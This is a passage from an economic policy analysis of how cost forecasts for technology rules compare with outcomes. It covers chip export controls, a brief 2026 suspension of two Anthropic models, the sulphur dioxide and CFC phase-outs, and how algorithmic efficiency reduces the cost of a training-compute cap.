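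In a study for the Data Center Coalition, an industry association, the consultancy PwC attributed 4.7 million American jobs in 2023 to the data centre industry. About 600,000 of these were in the industry itself. The rest were at its suppliers or came from the spending of people who earned their living from it. This kind of model traces where money goes but doesn't account for what the same people would be doing if the data centres did not exist, so it cannot measure how many jobs a moratorium would destroy.

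A moratorium on new data centres also affects projects at an earlier stage than a training pause does. If a halt like New York's delays a $2 billion project by a year and the owner has not yet spent the money, the loss is closer to a year's return, or $160 million at 8 percent. Opponents of the halt can still truthfully describe $2 billion of investment as blocked. If the project moves to another state, the national cost is only the extra expense of building and running it there. The loss is much greater for an owner that has already bought the chips, because they become outdated before the building is ready.

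A trade association's cost estimates can be unstable. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, raised its estimate of the cost of tariffs from $90 billion to $180 billion a year within four months. The country's spare labour and capital cannot have changed enough in that time to explain the doubling, so other inputs must account for most of it. Unlike the cost of idle chips, part of the cost of tariffs goes to the government as revenue, which it can spend or use to cut other taxes. An economy-wide forecast that counts the whole payment as lost output leaves out these uses of the money.

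## Lost sales under export controls on chips and models

Export controls cost chip makers mainly the sales that the government forbids. Chip makers have forecast these losses since 2020, often in investor filings, so analysts can compare the forecasts with later sales.

### From current sales to lost sales

A forecaster usually starts with a company's sales to the restricted market and narrows them down:

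lost sales = current sales × share needing a licence × share refused × (1 − share replaced)

Suppose a company sells $10 billion of chips a year to China. Sixty percent of those sales need a licence, and the government refuses licences for 80 percent of that share, so the company loses $4.8 billion of orders. If Chinese customers replace a third of the lost orders with permitted chips and buyers in other countries take another third, the net loss is $1.6 billion. A lobbyist could still truthfully say that the rule affects a $10 billion market.

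Current sales are a poor basis for forecasting lost sales when the market is changing quickly. The forecast will be too low if Chinese demand would have doubled without the controls, and too high if customers have been stockpiling because they expect a ban. The share of sales needing a licence depends on legal wording that officials may clarify months later.

The share of blocked sales that a company can replace is the hardest to estimate because it depends on what engineers can redesign and whether the company's suppliers have spare capacity. If suppliers are already making as many chips as they can, the company can sell a chip barred from China to the next customer in the queue and lose only the difference in price, if any. If suppliers have spare capacity, the company loses the whole sale.

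### Company forecasts and later results

Nvidia disclosed on 31 August 2022 that it would need a licence to sell its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China. Fortune (2022) reported that the company could lose up to $400 million in sales. That was about 7 percent of the $5.9 billion in revenue Nvidia expected for the quarter. Nvidia was already offering Chinese customers products that needed no licence, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*.

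In October 2022, the United States also restricted sales of chip-making machinery to China. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, the largest American makers of these machines, warned investors of lower sales. The table compares the warnings with the companies' later earnings reports.

| Company and date | Forecast | Later result | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, August 2022 | Up to $400m of one quarter's sales at risk | Revenue of $5.93bn, against the $5.9bn expected before the rule | Chinese customers bought permitted chips |
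| Applied Materials, October 2022 | $150m to $650m less in one quarter | Revenue of $6.75bn, against the $6.65bn expected before the rule | Unclear, because total revenue does not isolate the rule's effect |
| Lam Research, October 2022 | $2.0bn to $2.5bn less in 2023 | China provided 48% of revenue by the third quarter of 2023 | Demand from Chinese makers of older types of chip, and later guidance from officials |
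| KLA, October 2022 | $600m to $900m less in 2023 | China provided 43% of revenue by the third quarter of 2023 | Demand from Chinese makers of older types of chip |
| Nvidia, April 2025 | Charge of up to $5.5bn for unsold chips and supply contracts | Charge of $4.5bn | Nvidia reused some of the materials |

In the clearest case of substitution, Nvidia told investors in November 2022 that sales of alternative products to China had largely offset the effect of the new licence requirement. In its forecast earlier that year, Nvidia had also warned that the rule might delay development of the H100 and force it to move some operations out of China, according to WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China*. Within a day, the government authorised the exports Nvidia needed to finish the chip, which removed much of that risk.

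The machinery makers' results do not show that their forecasts were wrong. They lost sales to China's most advanced factories, but Chinese makers of older types of chip bought far more machines than before. Some of these buyers were probably stockpiling in case of further restrictions, making purchases they would otherwise have made in later years. China's share also rose because memory-chip makers elsewhere were cutting their spending. If Lam could have supplied both groups of Chinese customers, it still lost the sales to the advanced factories, however well the rest of its business did.

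Nvidia's April 2025 forecast concerned the H20, a less powerful chip it had designed to comply with the earlier limits. The $4.5 billion charge covered chips and materials it could no longer use. Nvidia also said it had been unable to ship $2.5 billion of H20 chips that quarter and expected to lose another $8 billion of sales in the next.

Adding the charge to the lost sales would count part of the loss twice. Suppose a chip cost $4 to make and would have sold for $10. If a rule makes it worthless, the company loses the $4 it spent and the $6 of profit it expected, or $10 in total. Adding a $4 charge to the $10 of lost revenue gives $14, which overstates the loss by $4.

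The H20 also shows how hard it is to say whose decision caused a loss. According to Fortune (2025), the Trump administration signalled in July 2025 that it might allow the sales after all. But Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20 chips in the quarter that ended in October, and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. In January 2026, according to Tech Policy Press, the Commerce Department began reviewing licences for the more powerful H200 case by case, with a 25 percent tariff on each shipment and sales to China capped at half of US sales. By May, none of the chips approved for Chinese buyers had shipped.

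Sales that Nvidia loses because China discourages them are at most an indirect cost of the American rule. They may be one if China would have willingly kept buying had the United States never restricted the sales, but no one can determine that from Nvidia's accounts.

### The Boston Consulting Group's two scenarios

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, commissioned the most influential industry-wide forecast from the Boston Consulting Group. In *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors*, Varas and Varadarajan (2020) divided the world market into 32 types of chip and estimated how much of each type Chinese device makers bought from American suppliers. The total for 2018 was $49 billion, or 22 percent of American chip revenue.

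In the first scenario, the United States kept its restrictions on Huawei and other blacklisted companies. BCG assumed that these companies would replace all their American chips, and that other Chinese customers would look for new suppliers as a precaution. Those other customers would replace 50 to 100 percent of their American purchases where a non-American supplier had at least 10 percent of the world market, 30 to 40 percent where small non-American suppliers reached that share only in combination, and nothing where American companies had more than 90 percent.

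The second scenario was a complete ban on sales to Chinese customers. In both scenarios, American companies would also cut research as their revenue fell and then lose customers outside China to better-funded rivals. These further losses accounted for $8 billion of the $36 billion annual loss in the first scenario and $25 billion of the $83 billion in the second.

| | 2018 | Existing restrictions | Complete ban | Latest actual figure |
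|---|---|---|---|---|
| American share of world chip sales | 48% | 40% | 30% | 53.4% (2025) |
| American chip revenue | $226bn | $190bn | $143bn | $425bn (2025) |
| American research spending | $40bn | $30bn–$35bn | $16bn–$28bn | $76.8bn (2025) |
| Chinese companies' share of sales | 3% | 7% | 10% at first | 4.5% (2024) |

BCG expected the losses within three to five years. The figures for 2025 come from *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (LaRocca, 2026), which reports that the American share was the highest since 1984. LaRocca is the research director of the association that commissioned BCG's forecast. China's share comes from the Semiconductor Industry Association's *2025 Factbook* (2025), which also puts South Korea's share at 21.1 percent. BCG had predicted that South Korea would overtake the United States after a complete ban.

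Neither scenario matches the controls the United States adopted. It never banned all chip sales to China, and American companies still had at least 45 percent of the Chinese market in 2024. The Commerce Department also licensed some companies to keep selling older products to Huawei, whereas BCG had assumed all such sales would stop.

The October 2022 controls also affected different products than BCG's first scenario did. BCG expected most of the losses in chips for phones, computers and consumer electronics, which Chinese buyers could get from other suppliers. The controls targeted advanced AI processors, which BCG thought most Chinese customers could not readily get from non-American suppliers. Blocking the sale of such a chip hurts the buyer more, and the American seller is more likely to win the customer back if the rule changes.

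BCG's headline numbers also overstate the losses from restrictions because they compare each scenario with 2018. China was already subsidising its own chip industry, and BCG estimated that this policy alone would reduce American revenue to between $205 billion and $220 billion. Measured against that range, continuing the existing restrictions would cost $15 billion to $30 billion a year rather than $36 billion, and a complete ban would cost $62 billion to $77 billion rather than $83 billion. The study includes all the numbers needed for this correction, but people quoted the larger figures.

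The U.S. Chamber of Commerce repeated the $83 billion estimate and also forecast that a 13 percent loss of market share would cost American companies $95 billion in 2027. That implies a world market of about $730 billion. LaRocca cites a projection of $1.5 trillion for 2026, and 13 percent of that is $195 billion. Even if the Chamber was right about market share, its dollar figure was far too low.

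*Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, uses a model to estimate that American companies would lose about $77 billion in the first year of complete decoupling (an end to American chip sales to China). BCG's forecast was similar, at $83 billion, but American chip revenue had grown by about 40 percent by 2024, so the loss is about 24 percent of revenue in the newer forecast, compared with 37 percent in BCG's.

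### Why record sales do not make the controls free

American chip companies could have lost a great deal of revenue in China and still set revenue records, because the AI boom led customers elsewhere to buy every advanced chip they could get. Their revenue growth is therefore almost no evidence of how much the controls cost them. Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Led Boom to Turn Chips Into Trillion-Dollar Industry* (2026) attributes the industry's growth largely to AI.

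Professional forecasters underestimated the boom even a year ahead. In autumn 2024, the industry's statistics organisation predicted world chip sales of $697 billion for 2025, but actual sales were $796 billion. That error of almost $100 billion is larger than BCG's estimate for a complete ban. In February 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association expected sales of about $1 trillion for the year, and by August the statistics organisation was projecting $1.5 trillion. Because forecasts miss by this much, subtracting actual sales from expected sales cannot isolate the effect of an export control.

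BCG's forecast is better judged against what the American share would have been without the controls. If the controls caused the loss of 8 percentage points that BCG predicted, the share would otherwise have been about 61 percent in 2025, instead of the actual 53.4 percent. Eight points of that year's market is $64 billion.

Nvidia expected to lose $8 billion in sales in one quarter of 2025, which would be $32 billion over a year, or about 4 points. Other companies' losses would add to this, but sales to other customers would offset some of it, because Nvidia's suppliers could not make enough advanced chips for everyone. A loss of a few points is therefore plausible, but a loss of eight is unlikely. This estimate is rough because H20 orders in that quarter may have included stockpiling.

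### What happened to companies that lost Chinese customers

The best evidence on cost compares companies that lost customers with similar companies that did not, so that a boom affecting both largely cancels out. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, studies what happened to American suppliers when the government put their Chinese customers on its export control lists. It compares them with companies of similar size in the same industries that also sold to China, but not to the listed customers.

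In the 20 days after a listing, the share prices of 156 affected suppliers fell by an average of 2.5 percent relative to what the market's movements would have predicted. That was an average loss of $857 million in market value per supplier, or about $130 billion in total. Share prices are more informative here than they were for Anthropic's delay, because Crosignani and colleagues averaged 250 events between 2010 and 2022, which removes much of the effect of unrelated news on any one event.

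The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent relative to the comparison group. Operating profit fell by about a quarter of its usual level. Capital investment did not change significantly, which suggests they saw the loss as a setback rather than a reason to abandon their long-term plans. Banks also charged them more for loans.

Much of the damage came from lost business with customers that the government had not listed. Suppliers ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with these other Chinese customers and formed at least 60 percent fewer new ones. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that the suppliers feared further listings, or that a permitted customer would resell their products to a forbidden one. A forecast that counted only sales to the listed companies would have underestimated the losses. In the three years after a listing, the suppliers did not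 replace the lost customers with new ones in the United States or allied countries.

The $130 billion is a loss of market value, which reflects all the profit that investors expect a company to earn in future, so it cannot be compared directly with BCG's annual revenue figures. If investors expected the loss to be permanent and discounted future profits at 8 percent, $130 billion would correspond to about $10 billion of lost profit a year. The total is the average loss multiplied by 156. If small companies had the steepest percentage falls, applying the average percentage to large ones would overstate the total.

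The estimates for revenue and jobs may also be somewhat high because of how Crosignani and colleagues selected suppliers. Among suppliers whose customers appeared on the lists several times, they kept only those whose share price fell most after the first listing, which excluded 17 of the 156 suppliers. They wanted to leave out listings that barely mattered to the supplier, but this also selects cases in which investors expected harm. They report that including all suppliers gives similar but less precise results.

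The study's main limitation for AI policy is that it covers controls on sales to named customers, while the 2022 chip controls apply to a product sold to anyone in China. Nvidia had eager buyers elsewhere for its advanced chips, whereas a supplier of specialised parts for Huawei's network equipment probably did not. The 8.6 percent fall in revenue is therefore a poor estimate of what Nvidia lost.

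### The argument about rivals and research

The industry argues that the losses from export controls grow over time. In this account, Chinese customers turn to domestic suppliers, which use the revenue to improve their products and later compete abroad. American companies have less money for research and fewer sales over which to spread their fixed costs. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* explains this problem of scale. In a hypothetical case, if a chip costs $1 billion to design and the company sells 100,000 of them, the design adds $10,000 to the cost of each. If the company loses a fifth of those sales, the design adds $12,500.

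The evidence so far does not support the alarming forecasts about research spending. BCG predicted that research spending would fall below its 2018 level in both scenarios, but it nearly doubled. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research budgets, patents and earnings calls at 30 leading chip companies from 2017 onwards, and found no substantial evidence of harm. However, patents take years to appear, and the AI boom raised research budgets as well as sales.

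Research spending might have grown even faster without the controls. American chip companies spent about 18 percent of revenue on research in 2025. If Nvidia had earned another $32 billion in China and spent that share of it on research, its research spending would have been about $6 billion higher. But Nvidia could afford more research anyway, since its board approved another $60 billion of share buybacks in August 2025. The argument that lost sales reduce research is more convincing for a company with thin profits and few customers outside China.

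Whether lost sales fund Chinese rivals depends on who gets them. BCG expected Chinese companies to gain about half of the market share lost under the existing restrictions. In Long's model of complete decoupling, Chinese companies gain only $9 billion of the $77 billion that American companies lose, or 12 percent, while South Korean companies gain $21 billion and European Union companies $15 billion. Crosignani and colleagues found evidence of gains for both Chinese suppliers and suppliers in other countries. Listed Chinese companies formed more relationships with domestic suppliers, and their existing suppliers outside the United States earned more revenue.

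For advanced AI chips, the Chinese share is probably much higher than Long's average because no South Korean or European company makes a close equivalent to Nvidia's. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's advanced AI chip market had fallen from 95 percent to zero. Huang had warned that the controls would create an opening for Chinese suppliers, and he was right about Nvidia's position in advanced chips, though the company still sells less-advanced ones in China.

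Chinese companies' share of world sales of all chips grew more slowly than BCG had forecast. It rose from 3 percent in 2018 to 4.5 percent in 2024, while BCG had expected China's industrial policy alone to raise it to 7 to 10 percent by 2025. The comparison is imperfect because sales statistics may miss chips that Huawei designs for its own equipment, and a figure for all chips can hide rapid growth in AI chips.

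Extra demand also helps a rival only if the rival can manufacture more. Controls on chip-making machinery restrict Chinese production, so Nvidia's lost sales contribute less to Huawei's growth. This effect depends on other countries restricting their machinery too. Crosignani and colleagues note that Chinese companies bought more equipment from the Dutch company ASML for several years before the Netherlands imposed its own restrictions.

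In CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a reply to Marco Macchiavelli, a co-author of the New York Fed paper, accepts that controls reduce sales and profits but argues that American companies' position relative to foreign ones matters more. On that view, a control that costs Nvidia $10 billion may succeed if it slows Chinese competitors more than it slows Nvidia. This is a reasonable way to judge the policy, but a cost forecast should still include the $10 billion.

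### The June 2026 order on two Anthropic models

The United States first applied export controls to particular AI models on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that evening. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood the government to be concerned about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and that its other models remained available.

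A licence requirement can affect a much larger share of sales in practice than it covers in law, as happened with this order. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, so a rule about foreigners also stopped sales to Americans. Anthropic had refused to serve Chinese-controlled companies since September 2025, so a forecast that counted only sales to China, as chip forecasts usually do, would have put the loss close to zero.

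The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began returning the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

Anthropic's statement doesn't include a figure for the cost, but the company's revenue sets a rough upper limit. Anthropic earned about $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or $127 million a day, so its revenue from all products over 19 days was about $2.4 billion. If the two models would have provided 30 percent of that, and customers moved two-thirds of their use to Anthropic's other models, the lost revenue would be about $240 million. Both shares are guesses, and the loss would be smaller because some subscribers had already paid for the month.

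Customers also had costs that do not appear in Anthropic's revenue. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to check internal tools, automated agents and other software that sent requests to the two models. It warned that an employer could face export control duties if its foreign employees used a restricted model, even indirectly. A company that kept paying Anthropic could still lose a week of work to rerouting its software.

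Some customers may have left for good. The Chinese developer Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model the day after the order and advertised that any business could download it and run it on its own hardware. Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order, so the order did not cause the release. But the order made the advertisement more persuasive, because a customer that runs a downloaded model doesn't depend on the developer's continued permission. Anthropic's lost sales over 19 days would not include business from customers who decided months later that an American model was too risky to build on.

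Anthropic also made a much larger forecast, arguing that recalling every model with a narrow weakness of this kind would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by leading developers. That follows if every model has such weaknesses, as Anthropic believes, and if officials would recall a model for any one of them. The government lifted the order within three weeks and did not extend it to other developers' models, so the forecast remains untested.

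## How technical substitution lowers the cost of a limit

Forecasters usually estimate the cost of methods that firms already know, as they did with pollution equipment. For a limit on training runs, they assume firms will keep using today's algorithms, so they treat a smaller run as producing a weaker model for as long as the limit lasts. Harrington and colleagues note that regulators must often identify a way for firms to comply, which makes it hard for regulators to count on future inventions.

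When a cost forecast based on a known method is wrong, it is usually too high. If the method works as expected, firms will switch to a new one only if it is cheaper, so the forecast is close to a maximum. The forecast can be too low if the method works less well than expected. When the EPA banned the pesticide aldicarb in 1988, it correctly predicted what potato farmers would use instead but overestimated how well the substitutes would control pests. A virus spread, and the lost potatoes alone may have cost more than $100 million. The EPA had expected the ban to cost $135 million across all crops.

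### Sulphur dioxide from American power stations

The 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments capped sulphur dioxide from American power stations at about half the 1980 level. From 1995, the 263 dirtiest generating units needed a permit for every ton they emitted, and from 2000 nearly all units burning fossil fuels did. A utility could install scrubbers, which remove the gas before it leaves the chimney, or burn coal with less sulphur. It could also buy permits from another utility, or save its own for later.

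In the best-known account, industry forecast a price of $1,500 a ton for sulfur dioxide permits, which then sold for less than $100. Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues (2000), in *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities*, quote EPA head Carol Browner making this comparison in 1997. By her figures, the forecast was more than 15 times the actual price.

Other forecasts were much lower. Burtraw (1998), in *Cost Savings, Market Performance, and Economic Benefits*, considers a 1990 study the most useful. The consultancy ICF prepared it for the EPA before Congress passed the law. Montero and Ellerman (1998), in *Explaining low sulfur dioxide allowance prices*, prefer a 1993 forecast by the utilities' research institute, because the institute stated its assumptions in detail and utilities were planning around similar prices. All figures below except Browner's are in 1995 dollars.

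| Forecast or outcome | Dollars per ton | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Industry forecast, as Browner quoted it | 1,500 | Permit price |
| An early study of trading, 1990 | 742–1,032 | Permit price if trading worked perfectly |
| ICF for the EPA, 1990 | 579–760 | Cost of the last ton removed under the full cap |
| Utilities' research institute, 1993 | 273 | Permit price in 1995 |
| Outcome, 1995–96 | 105 | Average permit price |
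| Outcome, 1995 | 187 | Average cost of all reductions |

The utilities' forecast was 2.6 times the actual price. ICF's figure is for a cost that utilities would not face until about 2010, so it must be discounted before it can be compared with a price from the 1990s. Burtraw calculates that discounting it to the present reduces it by about two-thirds, to roughly $190 to $250. Harrington and colleagues report his preferred comparison as a forecast of $250 against an actual price of about $125, a ratio of 2.

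Researchers disagree about whether anyone seriously forecast $1,500 a ton. Smith, Platt and Ellerman maintain in *The cost of reducing utility SO2 emissions* (1998) that no initial estimate for the programme exceeded $1,000 a ton. Burtraw found one of $1,935, but it was based on the assumption that trading would work badly. Some of the larger total cost estimates came from studies of bills that never passed. One such bill, from 1983, would have forced the 50 dirtiest plants to install scrubbers. Government studies put its cost at $7.9 billion a year, and an industry study put it at $11.5 billion.

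Permits were much cheaper than expected, but utilities' total spending was about what had been forecast. ICF had predicted that the programme's first phase would cost $450 million to $860 million a year, and two later studies estimated the cost in 1995 at $726 million and $832 million.

The gap between price and cost comes largely from decisions that utilities could not reverse. Many of them ordered scrubbers in 1992 and 1993, when they expected permits to be expensive. Once a scrubber is built, running it saves money as long as permits cost more than the running expenses, so utilities kept using their scrubbers and demand for permits stayed low. Removing a ton with a scrubber cost $267 on average, including capital, when a permit cost about $105. Utilities therefore spent part of this money because they believed a forecast that was too high.

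Montero and Ellerman estimate that cheap low-sulphur coal from the western United States accounts for about $100 a ton, or 60 percent, of the difference between the expected price of $273 and the actual price. Irreversible investments account for 27 percent. The other 13 percent comes from utilities that volunteered extra generating units for the programme and from heavier use of the plants with scrubbers.

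Carlson and colleagues instead estimated how far the cost of removing another ton fell between 1985 and 1995 at a typical plant that switched fuel. They attribute about $200 of the fall to fuel prices and $50 to better technology. They also recalculated the long-run cost of the last ton using 1989 fuel prices and technology and got $560, close to the bottom of ICF's range. With newer prices and continued technical progress, the same model gave $291. Most of ICF's apparent error could therefore have come from assuming that 1989 conditions would last.

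Western coal became cheap mainly because laws passed in 1976 and 1980, which were unrelated to acid rain, let railways set their own freight rates. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, report that the average rate for carrying coal from Wyoming and Montana to Midwestern power stations fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. They attribute about a third of the programme's early emission reductions to rail deregulation. Those reductions would have happened without the cap, so they belong in the baseline.

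However, the savings from cheap coal are hard to separate from those due to innovation. Engineers had expected that older boilers could burn a mixture with no more than 5 percent low-sulphur coal, but experiments at some plants raised this to 40 percent. Scrubbers also improved, removing about 95 percent of the sulphur instead of the expected 80 to 85 percent. Burtraw argues that the cap helped to lower prices by making coal mines, railways and scrubber manufacturers compete for the same customers. A 1986 industry study had instead predicted that extra demand would make low-sulphur coal more expensive.

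Utilities could benefit from these changes only because the law let them choose how to cut emissions. If Congress had required scrubbers everywhere, the fall in coal prices would have saved them much less.

Permit prices later became useless for judging the original forecasts, because the $1,500 forecast could look nearly right or far too high depending on the year chosen. Prices passed $1,200 in 2005, after the government announced a much tighter cap, and fell to 56 cents in 2012, after a court decision and new state limits had removed most of the demand.

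### The phase-out of CFCs

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams, spray cans and cleaning solvents. CFCs destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. The Montreal Protocol, an international treaty signed in September 1987, limited them, and later amendments nearly ended production by the mid-1990s.

Hammitt (2000), in *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, tested two American forecasts, one from before the treaty and one from after it. The United States had restricted supply with tradable permits, so the market price of each chemical indicated what it cost users to give up another kilogram. *Social Cost of Technical Control Options to Reduce Emissions* (Camm, Quinn and colleagues, 1986), from the research organisation RAND, gave the earlier forecast, which priced specific technical options. Hammitt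 co-wrote the RAND report, so he was partly checking his own work.

The RAND forecast was far too high for two of the three main chemicals, CFC-11 and CFC-12. By the time their prices reached $6 to $8 a kilogram, Americans were using 40 to 60 percent less of them than in the baseline. The forecast had not included new compounds. From 1991, most new American cars used HFC-134a instead of CFC-12 in their air conditioners, though in 1986 nobody had a commercial process to make it. Two other new compounds replaced CFC-11 in important kinds of foam.

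For CFC-113, a solvent, the forecast was slightly too low. No single new compound replaced it, so users had to switch to other solvents and blends or change their production processes to need less solvent. The same forecasters, using the same approach in the same year, greatly overestimated the cost where chemists found a direct replacement and slightly underestimated it where each user had to adapt its own process.

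Hammitt found that the second forecast, which the EPA published in August 1988 after two years of intense research into alternatives, appeared to be too low. One reason was that governments had brought the deadlines forward, so firms had to make the cuts before the cheapest new technologies were ready. The EPA's pessimistic scenario was reasonably accurate for the cuts of 1990 and 1991. *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (Hammitt 2009), a later commentary, describes American compliance costs as comparable to the EPA's estimates.

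Other forecasts differed because they made different assumptions about substitutes and equipment. The National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) assumed that replacements would cost two to three times as much as CFCs and put the cost of the American phase-out at about $2 billion a year. CEI's *The High Cost Of Cool*, from a think tank that campaigns against regulation, predicted $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over ten years for refrigeration and air conditioning alone, or two to five times as much per year.

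Some savings from substitution were also temporary. The compounds that replaced CFC-11 in foam belong to a family that also damages ozone, though less, and whose production has to end by 2030. Firms that chose them saved money in the 1990s but faced a second replacement later.

### What better algorithms do to a cap on training

For AI developers, the equivalent of cheap western coal or a new refrigerant is algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of computation. A simple model multiplies the two:

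effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a developer plans a run of 10^27 FLOP and a new law caps runs at 10^26. The developer can reach the planned capability once its algorithms are ten times as efficient. If efficiency triples every year, a run at the cap is worth 3 × 10^26 FLOP of today's training after one year and 9 × 10^26 after two, and passes 10^27 shortly afterwards. In general:

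delay in years = log(planned run ÷ cap) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency)

Here the delay is log 10 ÷ log 3, or about 2.1 years.

How much substitution lowers the cost of a limit depends heavily on the yearly gain in computing efficiency, and researchers' estimates of that gain vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a recent estimate of about 6-fold for modern models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval, 4.5 to 14.3 months).

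Some recent work points to slower algorithmic progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) could account for a gain of less than 100-fold for small training runs between 2012 and 2023. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues had found a 22,000-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues also cite Whitfill's argument that correcting Ho's figure for bias may reduce it about tenfold.

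| Gain in efficiency per year | Where the rate comes from | Delay under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues' limit for small runs | 5.5 years |
| 2-fold | Ho's figure after Whitfill's correction | 3.3 years |
| 2.7-fold | Halving every 8.4 months | 2.3 years |
| 3-fold | Low end of the range in *The Closing Window* | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | Recent estimate for modern models | 1.3 years |
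| 60-fold | High end of the range in *The Closing Window* | 7 months |

The confidence interval around 8.4 months alone allows for a delay of anywhere between 1.2 and 4 years.

Leaving out efficiency can make a cost forecast several times too high. Suppose the planned model would have provided the same benefit every year, indefinitely, and a forecaster discounts those benefits at 8 percent a year. Getting the model 2.1 years late loses about 15 percent of its total value. A forecaster who assumed that nobody would ever build its equal would count the full value as lost, which is too high by a factor of nearly 7. With a delay of 5.5 years, the loss is about 35 percent, and the same forecast would be about 3 times too high.

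These figures apply to one planned run, and a fixed cap falls further behind as developers plan larger ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of training compute for the largest models at about 5-fold a year. If efficiency triples every year, the model planned for a year later, with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, arrives 3.6 years late, compared with 2.1 years for the first, and the model planned for the year after that arrives 5 years late. So substitution greatly reduces the cost of a cap in its first years, but offsets less of it each year if the cap stays fixed.

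### Whether efficiency gains depend on large runs

The calculation assumes that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate after a cap stopped training runs from growing. Gundlach and colleagues give the best reason to doubt this. They trained small language models with different designs and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same performance. The most important comparison was between the Transformer, the design behind current language models, and the LSTM, an older design it replaced.

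The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, but only a 29th to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the largest runs of 2017, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 77-fold advantage. Most other improvements they tested gave less than a 2-fold gain, whatever the scale. They conclude that the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88 percent of the progress they can explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, and that both give bigger gains in larger runs.

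If that is right, part of what looked like steady invention was a few old inventions growing in value as developers spent more on compute. A cap would end that growth. Developers would still benefit from new designs, including any as good as the Transformer, but the yearly gain would be smaller than in the past and the delay would be longer than 2.1 years. The evidence requires a large extrapolation, because the largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million weights, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's.

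*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also finds that compute matters most at the frontier. Training compute there grew nearly 5,000-fold, while improvements shared by all developers raised efficiency only 7.5-fold, which would not fully offset a cap at a tenth of the planned run. But the paper finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach a given capability, partly because developers keep some methods to themselves. A cap could therefore cost an inefficient developer little if that developer can learn its rivals' methods, but cost the most efficient one much more.

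The two papers reach different conclusions about small models. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress at small scale has been far slower than people assumed, whereas the "Secret Sauce" paper finds the largest effects of technical progress below the frontier. Their different methods may explain some of this. Gundlach and colleagues rebuilt known improvements one at a time, so they could miss gains from data or unpublished tricks.

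There is also evidence for faster progress that would continue under a cap. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compares the falling cost of training with the falling cost of running models. Prices for a fixed capability have dropped 9-fold to 900-fold a year, but much of that reflects cheaper hardware and pricing decisions. Adjusted for hardware, the part due to algorithms is close to the rate for training. The agreement between these two separate measurements supports a rate of about 3-fold a year, although one of the paper's estimates rests on only two benchmarks and a few open models.

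A related objection is that researchers need large experiments to find efficient methods. For example, Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 that developers use extra compute mostly for bigger models and less for more data. Later researchers found that this advice was wrong for large runs, partly because the experiments behind it had been too small. Gundlach and colleagues also found that improvements interfere with one another. One set should have multiplied to a 21.7-fold gain but delivered only 7.9-fold when they combined it, so a developer cannot test each change separately in small experiments and trust the combined estimate.

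This objection is weaker against a cap on the size of single runs than against a cut in research computing. A developer capped at 10^26 FLOP needs methods that work at 10^26, and it is allowed to run experiments of that size. The chips it had reserved for a run of 10^27 could do ten runs of 10^26. Dean and Larsen's proposal to limit research to 20 percent of a developer's computing would shrink the experiments, and efficiency would probably improve more slowly.

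### Using more computing after training

Developers can also make up for a smaller training run by running more computation each time someone uses the model, for example by letting it work on a problem for longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such methods as a source of capability beyond larger models and datasets. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute cuts the computation needed per use by about a factor of 10. By that estimate, a developer that trains with a tenth of the planned compute would need about 3 to 10 times as much computation per use.

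That is expensive for a popular product. A developer that would have spent $500 million a year running the larger model would have to spend $1.6 billion to $5 billion a year running the smaller one to give the same answers. The same substitution would be cheap for a laboratory that wants a few hundred very good answers to research questions, so a cap on training restricts rare, valuable uses less than everyday ones. The exchange rate is rough and does not hold indefinitely, because a weak model cannot solve some problems however long it works on them.

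### Chinese developers under the chip controls

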